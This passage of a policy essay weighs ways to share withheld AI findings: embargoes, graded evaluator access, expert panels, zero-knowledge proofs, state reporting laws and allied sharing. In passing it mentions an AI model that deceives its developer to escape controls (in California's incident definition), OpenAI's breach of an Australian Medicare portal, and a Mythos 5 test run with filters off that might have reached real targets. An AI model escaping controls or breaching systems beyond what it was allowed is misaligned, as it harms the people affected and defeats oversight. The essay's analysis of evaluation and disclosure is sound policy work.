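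*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a related effect, using a mathematical model in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know where it stands. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the first team to succeed wins nearly everything.

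Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably beneficial. His doubts were mostly about openness in code and science, and possibly about capabilities. Kokotajlo's argument does not require anyone to publish code or weights, so the two differ mainly over whether a developer should reveal what its best systems can do. This makes Anthropic's redactions hard to judge, because the evidence METR saw concerned both Anthropic's capabilities and the methods behind them.

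### What evidence would decide between them

Bostrom's argument for withholding works only if developers use their lead to work on safety. Researchers could test this by comparing how long companies delay their models for safety work when they are far ahead and when rivals are close. A delayed release is not enough evidence by itself, because a company can keep using the model internally. In November, a British MP asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. To judge such a pause, an outside evaluator would need to know whether staff had also stopped using the model to develop its successor, and what they had fixed in the meantime.

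A second test would check whether disclosure speeds up rivals. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare what one of them redacts with what the others already know. METR has worked inside four companies, though it would need their permission to use confidential information this way. If competitors already knew most of the redacted material, Anthropic's secrecy would protect very little, as Kokotajlo would predict. If they did not, publishing it could shorten the lead that Bostrom wants careful developers to have.

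The case for letting in outsiders depends on whether they find serious faults that insiders would not have found soon. METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest they can, but a list of new vulnerabilities does not show what the companies' own staff would have found in another three weeks. A fairer test would give an internal team and an external team the same system and the same amount of time. If both teams found mostly the same faults, a company could get much of the benefit by hiring more internal testers. If the outsiders found different and more dangerous faults, excluding outsiders would make the model less safe even if no secrets leaked.

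## Ways to share withheld findings without publishing them

A developer can let outsiders check its work without publishing it. Software companies, intelligence agencies and cryptographers have found ways to share a dangerous finding with a few people, or to convince the public that it exists, without publishing the details.

### Embargoes with a deadline

People who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor first and keep quiet for a fixed time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives vendors 90 days under its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor repairs the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that customers can install the update. A vendor that has nearly finished can ask for 14 more days. Without that extension, Project Zero publishes on day 90 even if the flaw hasn't been repaired. If attackers are already using the flaw,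 the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

The finder of a flaw decides to withhold it and tells only the vendor, but sets an end date in advance, which makes the embargo hard to abuse. Customers have no say, and until recently they seldom knew an embargo existed. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025).

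Deadlines work less well when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Under its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629, about 12 percent. Strictly enforced, the deadlines would eventually lead Anthropic to publish thousands of flaws that attackers could still use. The policy therefore allows exceptions, such as when a maintainer is making progress. The security company VulnCheck complained in its *anthropic ledger* that ten findings had passed an earlier 90-day deadline without publication. Some delay is reasonable when volunteers have to write the repairs, but an embargo that the holder alone can extend differs little from ordinary withholding.

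A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder still to handle, because it has no single vendor and no quick repair. Under the timetable set in June, US federal agencies had until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods. Suppose that rivals and leaks together end the exclusive period at a rate of 13 percent a year, as in the earlier invented example. The holder then has a 97 percent chance of still being the only one after 90 days, but only a 31 percent chance after nine years. The repair would take much longer than 90 days, and a deadline long enough to allow it would probably outlast the secret.

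*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Google's March announcement, defends withholding its quantum circuits on the grounds that researchers often postpone publication when a flaw is in hardware or requires a change to a technical standard. This justifies a long embargo but doesn't determine when it should end. The holder of a withheld method could release it once most internet traffic has moved to new encryption, with a fixed review date in case the move stalls.

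The holder could also name the affected algorithm immediately, as Project Zero names the product. Developers and agencies can fairly object that naming an algorithm reveals more than naming a product. Someone who learns that Windows has a flaw must still search millions of lines of code to find it, whereas an encryption algorithm may fit on a page.

### Graded access for outside evaluators

Outsiders who want to check an unreleased model need to use it, but developers seldom give them full access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access, matched to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

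| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with filters off | Basic facts, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal values and retrain the model on their own data | Test methods and how well the safeguards perform | A large jump in ability |
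| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full test reports and details of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Deeper access to a model can reveal rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate how likely that answer is without having to see it.

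How long evaluators have access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run standard tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Treating the three separately also makes uneven arrangements easier to describe. In autumn 2026, METR had about eleven weeks and extensive information at Anthropic, but did not test the unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite mix in July, when it ran Mythos 5 with some filters off.

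Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets or carry knowledge to competitors they also work for. Even a model's word probabilities can help reveal its size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered version of the model for a cyberattack. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and 20 days of testing can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and appointing one person to coordinate the work. The July incident at the UK institute suggests that accidents also need attention, since none of these measures would necessarily have kept Mythos 5 away from real targets.

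The developer usually decides which evaluators get access and when that access ends. An evaluator who gets too little access can complain publicly, but may not be invited back.

### Confidential briefings for independent experts

Some findings need expert judgement more than testing. Independent cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers before publication, but the public has neither papers on the unpublished encryption weaknesses nor an independent assessment of them.

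Soghoian proposes that the government brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, and that NIST, instead of the NSA, speak for the government. He says the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, has so far been the most useful source of technical information. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) quotes him saying the government "should be providing much clearer information".

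Experts who were free to speak could tell a hospital which systems to replace first and whether an attack needs a quantum computer, without revealing the method. They could also correct false rumours or say that they disagreed with the official assessment.

A small panel of experts would probably be enough to check a withheld finding. Suppose each expert has a 50 percent chance of missing an error and a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a given year. If they work independently, five experts have a 3 percent chance of all missing the error and about a 5 percent chance of a leak each year. With 20 experts, the chance of missing the error is almost zero, but the annual chance of a leak is 18 percent. After the first six experts, each additional one raises the annual chance of a leak by more than they lower the chance of missing the error.

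The choice of experts matters more than their number. If the NSA or a developer can pick the panel and drop anyone who dissents, the public has little reason to trust its verdict. Requiring security clearances creates a similar problem, because people with access to the most sensitive classified information generally have to let the government review what they write about it, so a cleared expert may not be free to speak. The requirement would also exclude most foreign cryptographers, although people in other countries rely on the same encryption.

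NIST has published civilian encryption standards for decades, but the Dual EC affair damaged its reputation. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that one outside reviewer, the cryptographer Bart Preneel, wanted all dealings between NIST and the NSA to be public and documented. NIST also has far fewer cryptographers than the NSA. It could speak independently about the 2026 findings only if it received them in full and had enough staff to check them.

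An intelligence agency can object that every person it briefs is a new target for foreign spies. The NSA reportedly proposed rules that follow this reasoning by limiting sensitive research to people with clearances. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts expected the rules to harm national security. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argued that limits on finding weaknesses could leave the government more exposed, and favoured open research with responsible disclosure. Briefings can take place alongside open research, which a clearance requirement would mostly replace.

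### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people of a claim without revealing the evidence. Suppose, for example, that Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still can't tell which is red.

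Software can now produce zero-knowledge proofs about other programs. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, uses the example of a program that adds two private numbers. Someone who enters 2 and 3 can publish the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

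Security researchers have applied the idea to software flaws. The US defence research agency DARPA (2021) reported that a team had proved it could open a smart lock without revealing how. Google went further in March 2026 by using such a proof to disclose a new and improved attack.

#### How Google's proof worked

Google wanted to show that it had an efficient quantum circuit for adding points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve, the step that takes the most computation in breaking a key. It wrote a public program that took the secret circuit as private input, ran the circuit on 9,024 random test cases and counted its qubits and operations. The published proof shows that some circuit passed every test within the stated limits. The program derived the test cases from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose easy ones.

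If a circuit gave wrong answers on 0.1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be

0.999^9024 ≈ 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,300. The tests cannot show that the circuit is always right, but an attack needs it to work only most of the time.

Trail of Bits forged a better result within about two weeks. The checking program had two relevant bugs. One let an attacker label operations so that the program carried them out without counting them, and the other allowed steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. Google's checking software accepted the company's forged proof that a circuit used no Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, when it really used almost 6 million. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

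Such bugs are fairly common. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes 14 previously unknown flaws in systems of this type, which protect billions of dollars of cryptocurrency. The maintainers have fixed all of them. People who accept a zero-knowledge proof have to trust a lot of complicated software instead of trusting the scientist.

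#### How long the circuits stayed secret

The researcher in Rennes who matched Google's circuits within two months also published the code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits that use about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reported circuits from a project called ECDSA.Fail that were below Google's limits for its own low-gate version, though differences in counting and testing rule out a strict comparison.

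Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to copy Google's approach, but Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, now thinks researchers should publish openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws many more people to the problem, and that criminals or spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method. Trail of Bits adds that defenders and other scientists eventually need the technical details, which a proof cannot give them.

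This technique would be hard to apply to the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. A useful proof has to state which algorithm the attack breaks, and the companies are keeping that secret. They could prove that at least one of ten named algorithms is weak, but this would hardly help a hospital decide what to replace. A claim is also easiest to prove when a program can test it. Nobody can run an attack that would take a trillion years, so the companies would have to prove mathematically how long it would take.

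The holder still decides who sees the method and when. Anyone can check the proof, but outsiders can challenge the secrecy only by rebuilding the result, as Schrottenloher did.

### Legal duties to report, publish and undergo audits

In all these arrangements, the holder largely decides what to share, though state laws can take away some of that choice. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

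| Duty | Who gets the information |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California and New York) | The public, with some redactions |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use (California) | The same office |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (New York) | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
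| Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 (Illinois) | An independent auditor |

California's summaries are especially relevant to withheld models because they cover internal deployment. The public does not see the summaries because the law exempts them, along with the incident reports, from public records requests. California will instead publish an anonymised overview each year.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. These protections do not cover disclosure to journalists. They also leave out most engineers, who may have to rely on more general employment law.

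The definitions leave larger gaps. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which injured nobody, would probably not have qualified. Nor would the discovery of a weakness in encryption, since a mathematical finding is not an incident. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

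Developers object that reports can expose trade secrets and that different rules in each state are expensive to follow. The Trump administration has also opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. Security officials could add that a state office holding many companies' confidential reports would attract spies. These concerns justify uniform rules and secure storage, but not leaving disclosure entirely to the developer. Legislators set these duties in public, and companies can challenge penalties in court, while most people affected by secrecy have no similar way to challenge it.

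### Sharing with allies or an international body

Governments often share secrets with allies on condition that the allies do not pass them on. The NSA recently briefed Britain about the encryption weaknesses under such an arrangement, for example. The country sharing a secret chooses who receives it and can stop sharing at any time, while excluded countries can only protest. Such agreements can also bypass safeguards at home, since they exempt some flaws from the equities board's vote.

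Financial regulators obtained a broader arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Australia's financial regulator and several Asian ones joined American agencies in a coordinated monitoring group. Regulators had privately objected that the partner programme, which excluded most of them, shared its findings too narrowly. Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens* adds that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that they could share important findings more widely. Regulators can use a list of flaws to protect banks without having the model that found them, so the findings can be shared with more organisations than the model can.

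Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give public bodies control over access to the models as well. They propose three tiers: open models for learning, more capable models for registered researchers and businesses, and frontier models for vetted organisations whose use would be recorded. National safety institutes or an international standards body would set the tiers instead of developers. They would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier:

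*tier* = max(*capability*, *autonomy*, *consequence*, *use and safety*)

A school tutor built on a frontier model would therefore be in the top tier, even though its purpose is harmless. This would stop developers from avoiding controls by relabelling a product, but it could keep good tools from ordinary users. Toh and Jain would also forbid developers to publish the weights of top-tier models, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards cheaply. That would come too late for models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. The proposal is also designed for models rather than findings, and nobody can take back a finding once it is shared.

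An international body would have to decide which countries could join. If China and Russia were members, American agencies would refuse to share their most sensitive findings. Without them, the body would be an alliance, and the excluded countries would have good reason to build their own capabilities. Companies might also fear that foreign officials would pass secrets to local competitors. The H5N1 plan failed partly because nobody had settled such questions beforehand, so governments would do better to agree on members and rules before they have a finding to share.

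A holder can combine several of these arrangements. For the encryption weaknesses, a small panel could check the findings now, the government could name the affected algorithms once the most critical systems had switched to others, and the companies could publish the methods later.

| Arrangement | Secrecy kept | Errors caught | Power spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo with a deadline | High for months, doubtful over years | Few before publication, many afterwards | To the vendor, then to everyone |
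| Graded evaluator access | High if the weights stay with the developer | Many, given enough depth and time | Little, since the developer chooses the evaluators |
| Expert briefings | Fairly high with a small panel | Most mathematical errors, if the experts are independent | Some, if the experts can speak freely |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides the method but reveals that it exists | False claims, if the checking software is sound | Almost none until someone rebuilds the result |
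| Reporting and audit laws | High for confidential reports | Incidents that meet the legal definition, and faults that auditors find | To state officials, auditors and courts |
| Allied or international access | Falls as more countries join | Depends on the members' expertise | Among member governments, seldom to the public |
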